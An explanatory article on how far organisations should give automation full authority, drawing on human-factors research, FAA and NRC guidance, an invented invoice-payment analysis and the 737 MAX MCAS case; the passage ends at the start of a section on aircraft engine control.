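# Giving automation full authority: what still depends on people, and what happens to the organisation when it fails

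## What full authority means, and the dispute over removing people

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. Most automated systems still leave part of that work to people. An autopilot holds a course that a pilot chose, and a bank's software flags an odd payment for a clerk to look at. A smaller group of systems has full authority, meaning that they carry out a whole function and may act on their decisions without a person's approval or supervision. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and with each other, have argued for more than forty years about how far organisations should go in giving systems this authority.

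Authority is different from ability. Suppose an online shop has software that can read a customer's complaint, judge whether the claim is sound and refund the customer's card. For six months, a clerk has to press a button before any money moves. Then a manager removes the button. This changes what the software is permitted to do, but its abilities are the same and it makes the same mistakes at the same rate. A manager can also give this permission to software that judges claims badly, and the money will still go out.

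### The four functions of a task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split any task into four functions: acquiring information, working out what it means, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each function separately and to any degree, so a system may be fully automatic in one and fully manual in another.

When a customer reports that a £40 lamp arrived broken, the shop first acquires information by pulling up the order, the delivery date, the customer's photograph and any earlier claims. It then works out what the information means by judging whether the photograph shows real damage and whether the claim looks honest. Next it decides whether to offer a refund, send a replacement or refuse the claim. Finally it acts on that decision, for example by sending the money and closing the case. The shop could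 divide this work between a clerk and software in many ways, and the table gives five of them.

| Arrangement | Acquiring information | Working out what it means | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual desk | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Lookup tool | Software | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Approval button | Software | Software | Software proposes, clerk approves | Software |
| Veto window | Software | Software | Software, unless a supervisor cancels within an hour | Software |
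| Full authority | Software | Software | Software | Software |

From the approval button downwards, the shop could be running identical software. Only the deciding column changes.

In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a finer scale of ten levels. *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) reproduces it in plain words. At the lowest level the system offers no help. At the next three it lists every option, then a few, then one. At the fifth it acts if the user approves, and at the sixth it acts unless the user vetoes in time. At the top four levels the system acts before anyone is told, and the levels differ in whether it then informs the user always, on request, when the system decides to, or never. Whether these four levels amount to full authority depends on what happens after the user is informed. A supervisor who reads each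 notice and can reverse a refund the same afternoon is still supervising, but nobody is supervising if the only notice is a monthly summary that goes unread.

The ladder works well as a vocabulary, but Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question whether such levels predict how people will perform and whether they help anyone design or run a highly automated system. Parasuraman and colleagues, however, intended their own scheme to guide the choice of what to automate. A designer who follows it first considers how an arrangement affects the performance of the people in it, then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A mistaken £40 refund costs a shop little, which is one reason it might give automation full authority over such refunds but not over a £4,000 claim.

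### Authority, control and responsibility

Authority is permission to act. Control is noticing what is going on, choosing a response and carrying it out. Responsibility is the duty to answer for the result. In fairness, whoever must answer for an outcome should also have the permission and the means to affect it, but automation easily leaves people responsible for outcomes they can't control. The approval button gives the clerk authority over every refund, and the clerk will be blamed for bad ones. But if the software presents 600 claims an hour, the clerk has six seconds for each, and control has in practice passed to the software.

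Somebody also has the authority to change the arrangement, by switching the software off or sending claims back to the clerks. An organisation can keep this authority even when it gives a system full authority over individual decisions.

If a shop requires a clerk to approve each automated refund, refunds stop when the clerk leaves and resume when the clerk returns. If a supervisor can only cancel refunds, they continue whether or not the supervisor is there, and a bad one goes through unless the supervisor is watching and has time to cancel it. If the shop has neither, it learns about a run of bad refunds from its accounts, an audit or angry customers.

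In remarks published by Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE), Professor Sharples said that it is no longer simple to assign responsibility for each part of a task to either the person or the engineered system. In *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, Chirgwin describes the weakening of people's authority to make decisions as one of the under-recognised risks of intelligent systems in high-risk industries.

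### The 2022 white paper

*Human Factors in highly automated systems* (2022) is a white paper from Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), written for people who influence decisions about technology but have little or no background in the subject. It is built around nine principles, two of which directly concern full authority.

One argument is that automation nearly always changes people's role in a system and seldom removes it. Often nobody intended or foresaw the changes. They can make people's remaining tasks harder and disturb working relationships, lines of communication and people's ability to exert authority. In the shop, the clerk who used to approve refunds now handles only the claims that the software rejects, and so spends the day with customers who have already been refused.

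The other principle is that, for each task, an organisation should be clear about which of the four functions the automation can perform, and under what conditions it will have authority over them without human oversight. "The system handles refunds" is too vague, while "The system pays claims under £50, with a photograph, from customers who have made no other claim this year" comes much closer, because everyone can see where the permission ends. A further principle is that the organisation should be equally explicit about the balance between authority, responsibility and control.

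CIEHF calls acquiring, interpreting, deciding and acting the "four core functions". The phrase can mislead, because managers commonly use "core function" for the work that an organisation exists to do. A clearer name for the managers' sense is "essential function", meaning one without which the organisation cannot deliver its main service. Handling a refund involves all four of CIEHF's functions, yet an online shop could suspend refunds for a week and keep selling, whereas it could not suspend taking payments. Automating a "core function" might therefore mean that software now fetches the order history, or that the whole business stops if the software fails.

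The institute expects that people, at some level, will have to monitor, supervise and answer for the automation, but it also warns against unrealistic assumptions about how well people can monitor a system that gives them little to do for long periods. These principles are compatible if people monitor results over time, such as the weekly share of refunds that turn out to be wrong, and don't claim to watch each decision. Even then, people still have a good deal of work, and the institute adds that automation can require them to be more reliable in inspection, calibration, maintenance and testing. Such work is generally called residual reliance, and function and task analysis are the methods for finding it.

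### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of the later writing on the subject starts from the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and her examples come mainly from process plants, with some from the flight deck. She begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate the role. The designer automates what is easy to automate and leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate, whether or not they suit a person. Those tasks are mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

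Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring the process, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Operators' knowledge of the plant also suffers, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

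Operators also need a current sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get the feel of the process. An operator who must respond suddenly doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so taking over requires more skill than routine operation, from someone who has had less practice.

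Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Plants therefore need alarms to detect problems, and someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A more serious problem is that no person can check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it was installed to decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and it is hard to know how far to trust that judgement if human judgement was not good enough for the job in the first place.

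Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators switching the process to manual. She saw a final irony in that the most successful systems, where people seldom need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

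The paper is a short review that draws on other people's studies and on reasoning about how plants work. Later experiments on skill loss and takeover have quantified parts of it. Bainbridge did not oppose automatic control. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she wanted the system to shut itself down. This is a fail-safe stop, in which a system is designed to halt when there is trouble, to avoid doing harm. She worried more about automation that hides a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control. She wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously. The opposite is a silent failure, in which the system keeps running and gives wrong results without raising an alarm.

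### The case for all or nothing

These ironies, often cited as a reason to keep operators involved, are about as good a reason to remove them. If a person on standby cannot watch effectively, check the machine's decisions or take over with any skill, the standby arrangement protects far less than it appears to. An organisation might do better with a machine that handles the whole task, including failures, or with no machine.

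Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, argue for this choice, which they call the "cliff-edge" principle. A person should stay in active control until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, and the task should then go straight to full automation. They think the harm comes from automation that is almost reliable. A machine that failed every ten minutes would keep its operator alert, but an operator comes to depend on one that fails once a year, is unprepared when it does, and then, they observe, typically gets the blame. They also cite the psychologist James Reason's point that this kind of automation works best when people need it least.

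The familiar examples of successful full automation fit their account. People leave washing machines to run unattended. Stability control in a car brakes individual wheels faster than any driver could respond, so it would be useless if it had to wait for the driver's approval. Some fast jets cannot fly without a computer. Young and Stanton consider these last two acceptable because the automation takes over a limited sub-task completely. Bainbridge reached a similar position on process plants. She argued that if a failure develops within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever the investment, and that if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

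Removing the person also improves the design, because the designer can no longer label an awkward case "operator intervenes" and move on, but has to work out what the machine will do, even if the answer is only to stop. Young and Stanton report that some aviation planners already intend to go straight to full autonomy because they consider it less complex than a transition with a person in the loop, and that some developers of automated cars have considered skipping the partial levels of automation for a similar reason.

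Young and Stanton cite a 2017 RAND study by Kalra and Groves, whose models suggest that automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. By that estimate, waiting for perfect reliability would lead to avoidable deaths. Young and Stanton see some merit in this argument, but doubt that such figures allow for the human problems of partial automation. For the meantime, they propose using the same sensors to inform the driver. For instance, the equipment that adaptive cruise control uses to hold the distance to the car ahead could instead show drivers how fast they are closing on it, leaving them to control their speed.

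So the cliff-edge principle supports full authority but sets a very high standard for it. Young and Stanton write that the human problems disappear only when a system can do all of the task in all situations without oversight. In 2023 they thought driving would probably take several decades to reach that standard. Robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but they also use remote assistants, who respond when a vehicle requests guidance or gets stuck. Whether such a fleet meets the standard or is still in the middle ground depends on what counts as the task. If the task includes repair and recovery, very few systems meet the standard.

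Other researchers see more use in intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, examined these levels as a way of keeping operators involved and aware of the situation. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment with partial automation in which a computer found and identified a target and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task than they did under full automation. de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate whether driver and machine should act on the car together or hand control back and forth. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaces the single scale from manual to automatic with two dimensions, human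 control and computer automation, so that a design can have plenty of both. He accepts that some situations call for full control by either the human or the computer.

### The user in command

*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 Human Factors Design Standard, includes the rule that "Automated systems shall prevent the removal of the user from the command role." The stated reasons are that the user is ultimately responsible for the task and that automation can fail. Related rules require that users have an active part at every level of automation, and that people can still recover from an emergency or run the system by hand if the automation fails. The standard covers the agency's own systems, chiefly those for air traffic control and its facilities, so it does not set rules for what an aircraft maker may put in an engine.

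The first reason, that the controller will answer for the result and so must be in charge, is weaker than it looks because an organisation can reassign responsibility as well as authority. It could declare that the agency or the manufacturer answers for the automated decisions, and the controller would then have no claim to authority on that ground.

The second reason holds only if the person in command can do something useful when the automation fails, and Bainbridge doubted that they could. The standard addresses that doubt with its rule on active involvement, which evidence supports. Cardosi and colleagues cite studies in which air traffic controllers in a monitoring role were less aware of the situation than controllers in active control, although they might rate their own awareness the same in both roles, so they may not notice when they have lost awareness.

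The guidance also has an exception for urgency. Automation should be able to overrule the user, in a way the user cannot override, only when there is too little time for the user to decide. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) go further in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, arguing that whether the human must have final authority depends on the context. They use probability theory to analyse cases in which the machine itself starts the transfer of authority.

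*Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016) succeeded the 2003 text, and Cardosi and colleagues drafted a replacement for its automation chapter. Their guideline on active involvement says that users "should" have an active role, whereas the 2003 rule used "shall" and applied at any level of automation.

The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Both reject a role in which a person only watches. Young and Stanton want people in active control for as long as the machine is imperfect, which is still the case for most complex tasks, and this is consistent with the FAA text. The positions differ on what should happen once the machine can do the job alone, when the FAA's 2003 rule would still keep the user in command.

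### Evidence that would separate the two views

A little arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Let *f* be the number of failures a year that the machine cannot handle by itself, *c* the share of them that a person catches and puts right, and *h* the average harm from one that gets through. The person then prevents *f* × *c* × *h* of harm a year. People also override correct decisions. If that happens *w* times a year and does harm *d* each time, keeping the person makes the system safer only when

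*f* × *c* × *h* > *w* × *d*.

Bainbridge's argument implies that the catch rate *c* falls as *f* falls, because rare failures leave people out of practice. If the failures and the catch rate both halve, the person prevents only a quarter as much harm as before, and the wrong overrides continue. The FAA rule on active involvement is an attempt to keep *c* high. A first test would be to measure the catch rate in real operations over years in which the automation improved. If it stays high with practice and good design, there is a strong case for keeping a person in command, but if it collapses whatever the training, there is a strong case for the cliff edge.

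The number of failures may also depend on the arrangement. A designer who cannot count on an operator may build better failure handling, or may leave some failures unhandled. Finding out would require comparing whole arrangements doing the same work under equally hard conditions: a person whom the machine only informs, a machine with a person on standby, and a machine alone with a designed response to failure. The comparison would have to count rare disasters as well as everyday errors, and the results would probably vary with whether harm develops in seconds or days and whether stopping is harmless or deadly.

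None of this captures what people do after the failure. When a system is out of use for a day, people are valuable because they can carry on its function manually, and an experiment on one operator at one console will miss that. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions for complex workplaces. That leaves the records of real systems, which are incomplete for both operators and designers. Accident files tend to understate what people catch, because an operator who corrects a fault may leave no incident report, while one who misses it will appear in an inquiry. Designers' mistakes are also hard to count. Bainbridge found that people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish because the numbers were so difficult to interpret.

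## How function and task analysis finds the people a system still needs

A system still depends on people after an organisation stops requiring them to approve its decisions. For example, a clerk corrects mistyped bank details before the software reads them, a contractor remembers why an alarm threshold was set at its current level, and a manager has the only login that can stop payments at the bank. Descriptions of the automation often leave these people out, and the organisation may discover that it depended on the contractor only after the contractor retires.

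Function analysis lists what a system must achieve and assigns each part to people or machines. Task analysis then breaks each part into steps and records the information, time, skill and access each step needs. Control room designers use both to work out what operators will do, but they are just as useful for a system with no operator.

### The method in order

The analyst starts by listing the functions without saying who or what performs them. For example, the analyst writes "Pay each supplier the right amount by the due date" rather than "Run the invoice software", because an analysis that starts with the software won't cover how suppliers get paid when it is down.

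The next step is to allocate the functions between people and automation. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020) reports that some designers still automate whatever they can at an acceptable cost and leave the rest to people, the practice that Bainbridge criticised.

The analyst then breaks the functions into tasks, including the automated ones. When an automated function fails, it leaves tasks for people, and each task needs a particular person. Someone has to detect the failure, and they need a source independent of the system, such as a bank statement, because a silent failure will go unnoticed if the only evidence is the system's own dashboard. Someone has to diagnose the fault. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) recommends displays that help operators tell whether the problem is in the automation or in the equipment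 it works with. Someone must also have permission to stop the system and a working switch to do it.

While the system is out of use, someone has to carry on its work. This manual fallback may need more people than the organisation now employs. Someone else has to restore service, which includes finding out which jobs the system finished before it failed. Finally, someone has to answer calls from the people affected and correct wrong decisions. Engineers easily miss this last task because it happens outside the technical system.

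The system also depends on people for routine work. They enter data, calibrate sensors and thresholds, maintain equipment and install updates while everything appears normal. A mistake in this work can cause a later failure.

How much of this an analyst finds depends on where they draw the system's boundary. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024), which is about highly automated warships, warns that a boundary drawn too narrowly can hide a need for skilled and attentive operators. In one example, a team has a leader and several operators, each in charge of a subtask. The designers automate two of the subtasks and leave one operator monitoring both. Each piece of automation may look complete on its own, but the team now has the kind of monitoring job that people do badly.

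Adding another layer of automation to handle failures does not necessarily remove the need for a person. Frizell and Weir point out that if the recovery system is also overwhelmed, the operator steps in later, after more damage has been done and with less understanding of what has happened.

### The nuclear regulator's version

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, has one of the most detailed formal versions of the method. Its staff use the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) to judge how well an applicant has designed a plant for the people who will run it. The current revision, from 2012, is guidance rather than law. It covers twelve elements, from managing the design programme to monitoring people's performance once the plant is running.

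Applicants start with a plant's two overall goals, protecting the public and generating power, and work down. The safety goal depends on functions such as controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the reactor, which in turn depend on processes, systems and components. In the NRC's illustration, one line runs from safety through heat removal to a single relief valve.

For each high-level function, the applicant must state its purpose and the signs that it is needed, available, operating, achieving its purpose and ready to end. The difference between operating and achieving its purpose is especially useful. A flow reading confirms that water is moving through a pipe, but only the level in the reactor vessel confirms that the water is having the intended effect. Similarly, in an office system, a count of payments sent is evidence that the software is running, but little evidence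 that the right suppliers got the right amounts.

The applicant then assigns each function one of five levels of automation, from manual to fully automatic, and gives the technical reasons. Reasons to automate a function include very short response times, constant repetition and a need for great precision. Reasons to give it to people include the need for knowledge and judgement, and the need to keep them aware of the situation in case they have to take over.

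The allocation must also cover people's duties to monitor automatic functions, detect when those functions degrade and take manual control. The applicant then adds up all the tasks it has assigned to people, because tasks that are reasonable individually may be impossible to do together.

Task analysis starts with a detailed narrative of what people have to do. The applicant then identifies the alarms, information, controls, tools and communication each task requires, how long it takes, how many people it needs and what they must know. The tasks must include maintenance, testing and emergency work, as well as recognising that automation has failed and carrying out the backup response. After this analysis, the applicant groups the tasks into jobs and decides how many staff the plant needs.

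### Human actions on which safety depends

A plant has too many tasks for all of them to get equal scrutiny, so the NRC identifies "important human actions" from two sources. The first is a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various accidents are and how much each human action affects the risk. The second is the set of accident analyses that the applicant submits for its licence. If one of these analyses relies on an operator doing something ("credits" the action, in the NRC's terms), the action is important even if the risk assessment ranks it low.

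Applicants must also consider common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent copies at once. For example, four identical digital controllers give little protection against a software error they share. The backup may then be a person, and the NRC treats that person's action as important too.

An applicant has to show that people can carry out each important action in time. It works out the time available from how the plant would behave in the accident. It estimates the time required from a written sequence of steps, including mental ones such as diagnosing the problem and choosing a response, and adds a margin. Suppose a tank will run dry in 30 minutes and operators need 18 minutes to refill it. With a 6-minute margin, the total is 24 minutes, so the action fits. If two of the operators first need 15 minutes to reach the site, the total rises to 39 minutes,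 which is more than the time available.

Other conditions keep the estimate from being too optimistic. The sequence may use only the alarms, displays and controls that would be working in that accident. If extra staff are needed, the estimate must include the time to call them in. Applicants who rely on expert judgement must take steps to reduce bias and must assess the uncertainty.

When an existing plant changes what its people do, the NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* calls for a detailed human factors review of high-risk actions and a minimal review, or none, of low-risk ones.

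### When a reactor may do without conventional operators

Designers of small reactors have a strong reason to cut staff. Labour makes up well over half of a typical nuclear plant's operating and maintenance cost, according to a 2012 paper that O'Hara and Higgins quote. The NRC's new rules for advanced reactors (Part 53) set out when a plant can operate without conventional licensed operators.

Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported in March that the commission had finalised the rules more than a year before its legal deadline. They took effect on 29 April, according to the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The rules are optional, so applicants can still use the older routes in Parts 50 and 52, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

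Part 53 divides plants into two classes. In an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", safety may depend on people acting during an accident, and individually licensed operators run the plant. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" must meet five criteria, which appear in the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations:

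- The plant meets the safety limits without crediting any human action to control an accident.
- A risk assessment shows that it can handle the events analysed without such action.
- The function analysis and allocation show that no safety function relies on credited human action.
- The plant's response relies only on features that credible human mistakes cannot disable and that will not credibly need manual operation when equipment fails.
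- The analyses find no important human action that the plant needs as an additional layer of defence.

The usual search is for people a system needs, but the fourth criterion also covers people who could do harm. A cooling system that works by gravity would fail this criterion if a technician could plausibly leave its valve shut after maintenance and the design did not protect against that.

Even a plant that meets all five criteria needs people. "Generally licensed reactor operators" replace the conventional ones. The rule itself licenses anyone whose job may involve handling the controls, subject to conditions, so they do not apply for individual licences. Their employer must train and examine them under NRC-approved programmes. Part 53 in the eCFR lists what they must be able to do, including interpreting plant data, evaluating emergencies, shutting down the reactor, directing maintenance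 staff, controlling changes to the plant and notifying the authorities.

The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* lists further duties. Operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are. The company must have enough operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually and ensure that somebody is always responsible. It must also explain how it will provide maintenance, radiation protection, firefighting, security and emergency response.

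The operators continually monitor a plant that seldom needs them to act, which sounds like the job Bainbridge thought people could not do. However, the safety case does not depend on how well they do it. An operator who misses something may cost the company money or delay the emergency response, but the reactor should still cool itself.

The NRC has proposed going further for very small reactors. *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (May 2026), its draft of what would become Part 57, would permit remote and autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that the proposal could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet. In that case, analysing each plant separately could miss how many reactors might need the same person at once.

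### Authority with the machine, responsibility with a person

*Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) reviews the research on dividing work between people and machines and draws five requirements from it. Each person or machine must be able to perform every function it is given, and to perform all of them together. The division must require only a reasonable amount of teamwork and must suit the way the work changes over time. It should also be designed deliberately.

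The teamwork requirement draws attention to a common mismatch, in which a machine has authority over a function but a person remains responsible for the outcome. That person has good reason to check what the machine does, since they will be blamed if it goes wrong. Checking takes time, information and skill, so the allocation has created a new task. The designers may nevertheless have recorded the function as fully automated and given nobody time to check it.

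The organisation has to move the responsibility to someone else, give the person responsible the time and means to check, or limit that person's duty to something feasible, such as examining a weekly sample.

### An invented example: paying invoices

Imagine a building-supplies company that receives 60 invoices an hour, eight hours a day. Its software has full authority. It reads each invoice, compares it with the order and the delivery record, decides whether to pay and instructs the bank. The finance manager remains responsible for every payment. At one minute each, checking the day's 480 payments would take the manager's entire eight-hour working day.

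The table lists tasks an analyst might find. All the details and times are invented. "Time available" is how long the company has before it suffers serious harm, and "time needed" is how long the staff took in a drill.

| Task | Who | Skill | Access | Time available | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect wrong or missing payments | Accounts supervisor | Knowing what a normal day looks like | Bank statement | 4 hours | 1 hour |
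| Stop payments | Finance manager | Judging when to halt | Personal login at the bank | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Diagnose the fault | Contract engineer | Knowing the payment rules and the bank connection | Logs and program code | 4 hours | 5 hours, including 2 to arrive |
| Pay invoices by hand | Three clerks | Matching invoices to orders | Orders, supplier list and bank website | 4 hours to start | 1 hour to start |
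| Restore service | Engineer and finance manager | Finding out what the software had already paid | Backups and bank records | 2 working days | 1 working day |
| Deal with suppliers | Purchasing officer | Knowing who might halt deliveries | Contact list, and permission to promise a date | 1 working day | 3 hours |
| Enter new suppliers | Clerk | Confirming bank details by telephone | Supplier records | 1 working day | 20 minutes |
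| Calibrate matching limits | Accounts supervisor | Judging which price differences to accept | Settings and past payments | 1 month | Half a day |
| Maintain and update the software | Contract engineer | Testing changes to tax rules and bank formats | Separate test copy | 2 weeks' notice | 2 days |

The diagnosis takes an hour longer than the company can wait. The company could pay for a faster call-out, train a second engineer or find a way to tolerate a longer wait. It looks able to stop payments well within the time limit, except when the finance manager is on holiday, because nobody else has a login.

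The times do not show whether the clerks would have the records they need. The company stores the orders and the supplier list in the database that the invoice software uses, so the clerks would lose both if the database failed. This is why the NRC insists that a backup action use only equipment that would still be working. A nightly copy on a separate machine would solve most of this problem. Clerks who joined after the automation may also never have matched an invoice by hand.

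### How fast the work piles up

The table establishes whether the clerks can start, but the company also needs to know how far they will fall behind. The manual fallback has a fallback capacity, meaning the amount of work it can handle per hour. If work arrives faster than that, the backlog after *t* hours is

backlog = (arrival rate − fallback capacity) × *t*.

Each clerk takes 12 minutes over an invoice, so three clerks can pay 15 an hour. If the software is out of use for two working days, or 16 hours, the backlog reaches

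(60 − 15) × 16 = 720 invoices.

The trouble does not end when the software returns, because new invoices keep arriving. Suppose that it can process 100 an hour. Only 40 of those come out of the backlog, so clearing it takes

720 ÷ (100 − 60) = 18 hours.

A two-day outage therefore disrupts payments for more than four days. If the clerks keep working alongside the software, the time needed to clear the backlog falls to about 13 hours. If the software could process only 60 an hour, it would never catch up without help.

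The formula assumes that invoices arrive steadily and that the clerks start immediately. If the clerks spend the first four hours waiting for instructions, the backlog grows by another 60 invoices, to 780. It would grow faster if the clerks were tired or unpractised.

The company can also use the formula to work out how many clerks it needs to keep the backlog below a chosen limit. To keep it below 400 after two days, the company would need to pay at least 35 invoices an hour by hand, which takes seven clerks. It may be cheaper to prioritise the most important invoices. If 10 invoices an hour come from suppliers who would halt deliveries over a late payment, three clerks can pay all of those on time, provided they can identify them. Britain's air traffic service faced a much larger gap between incoming work and fallback capacity when its flight-plan system failed in 2023.

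A silent failure creates another kind of backlog. Suppose the software sends 2% of payments to the wrong account for a week before anyone notices. Only 48 of the week's 2,400 payments are wrong, but staff may have to examine all of them to find the errors. At six minutes each, that takes 240 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for three clerks.

### A pilot who responds in seconds

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how an analysis can identify the right people and still misjudge what they can do. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that sets pitch balance. MCAS acted without the pilots' approval when they were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Boeing originally limited the stabiliser movement to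 about 0.6 degrees, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees when it extended MCAS to low-speed flight.

The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read falsely high, MCAS would push the nose down for up to about nine seconds. The pilots could counter it with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS would start again five seconds after they released the switches. A false reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

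Boeing had considered unintended activation of MCAS and relied on the pilots to correct it. It assumed that they would readily recognise the movement, pull back on the column, trim the aircraft and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for cutting power to the stabiliser motor. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* that federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have moved about 1.1 degrees by the time a pilot responded in four seconds, and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten.

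The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor fault that might cause the movement. Such a fault could also trigger the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots would have to interpret these warnings while the nose kept dropping. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses, and that the accident crews had not reacted as Boeing assumed.

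The assumption had some basis, since a crew could respond successfully, but Boeing needed crews to do so reliably. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had met the same fault, cut power to the stabiliser motor after several minutes and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but they could not then move the stabiliser enough by hand.

The NRC's method did not apply to aircraft, but it would have required an analyst to time the response in the conditions the fault would create. Pilots were also responsible for the aircraft while MCAS had authority over the stabiliser, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual. The redesign approved in 2020 changed the allocation as well as the training. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once per high-angle event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column.

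### Two objections to the method

Function analysis uses levels of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that these levels can predict performance in complex workplaces. A 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues had found consistent effects across 18 experiments, but only four of them had used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning combined those four with their own simulator study of licensed nuclear operators. The correlation between the level of automation and routine performance was absent in three of the five studies, strongly negative in one and perfectly positive in another. They accept that the levels may help to predict performance in simple settings.

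Practitioners have also had trouble using levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA working group which found that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels and then dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that don't fit any scale of levels. At a workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. David Kaber, whose paper Jamieson and Skraaning were answering, defends the levels as handy and as the best that researchers can currently offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts poorly should not be kept just because nothing has replaced it.

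The criticism weakens task analysis less than it weakens the levels of automation. In the invoice example, "fully automatic" is only a label for who does what. The useful findings are that an engineer takes five hours and that one manager has the only login, and the company can check both without a theory of automation.

Allocation is more open to criticism. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 1985 warning by Price that methods for dividing functions between people and machines depend on large amounts of data about human performance, which did not exist and probably never would. The best reply is to measure how well the people concerned do the task. The company could switch off its software for a morning and count how many invoices the clerks pay. NUREG-0711 similarly accepts evidence from operating experience and mock-ups, and requires tests of the complete system later. Drills are biased, though,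 because staff who expect one are calmer and better prepared than staff in a real emergency.

The other objection is that no analysis can list every failure. Frizell and Weir note that complex systems can fail even when every component works as its programmers intended, because the designers made a false assumption or the parts interacted in a way nobody foresaw. It is hard to plan for human intervention in a situation nobody has predicted.

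But an organisation can plan for the loss of a function without knowing the cause. Whether a flood, a software update or a criminal disables the invoice system, somebody still has to stop it, pay the urgent suppliers and answer the telephone. Part 53 similarly requires that operators have access to engineering expertise in situations that their procedures and training do not cover.

This reply is weakest for silent failures, since nobody starts the fallback while the system appears to be working. The company can reduce that risk by having someone compare a sample of payments with the original orders every week, using records that the software cannot alter. This check can catch errors whose cause the analyst did not foresee, but the company could still make wrong payments for up to a week before anyone looks.

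## Aircraft engine control with no manual backup

Pilots of most modern airliners cannot adjust the flow of fuel to their engines by hand. A computer on each engine does it, in a system called full authority digital engine control, or FADEC. To engineers, "full authority" means that the computer can command any fuel flow from none to the maximum. FADEC also has full authority in the broader sense that nobody approves or supervises what the computer does with the fuel. Airlines have relied on it since the 1980s, and it is the strongest example in favour of leaving people out of a function.

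### The pilot's part and the computer's part

A pilot who wants more thrust pushes a lever forward. A sensor turns the lever's position into an electrical signal, and no cable or rod runs from the lever to the fuel valve. A computer reads the signal together with the engine's shaft speeds, temperatures and pressures, calculates how much fuel will produce the requested thrust, and moves the valve. It repeats this many times a second.

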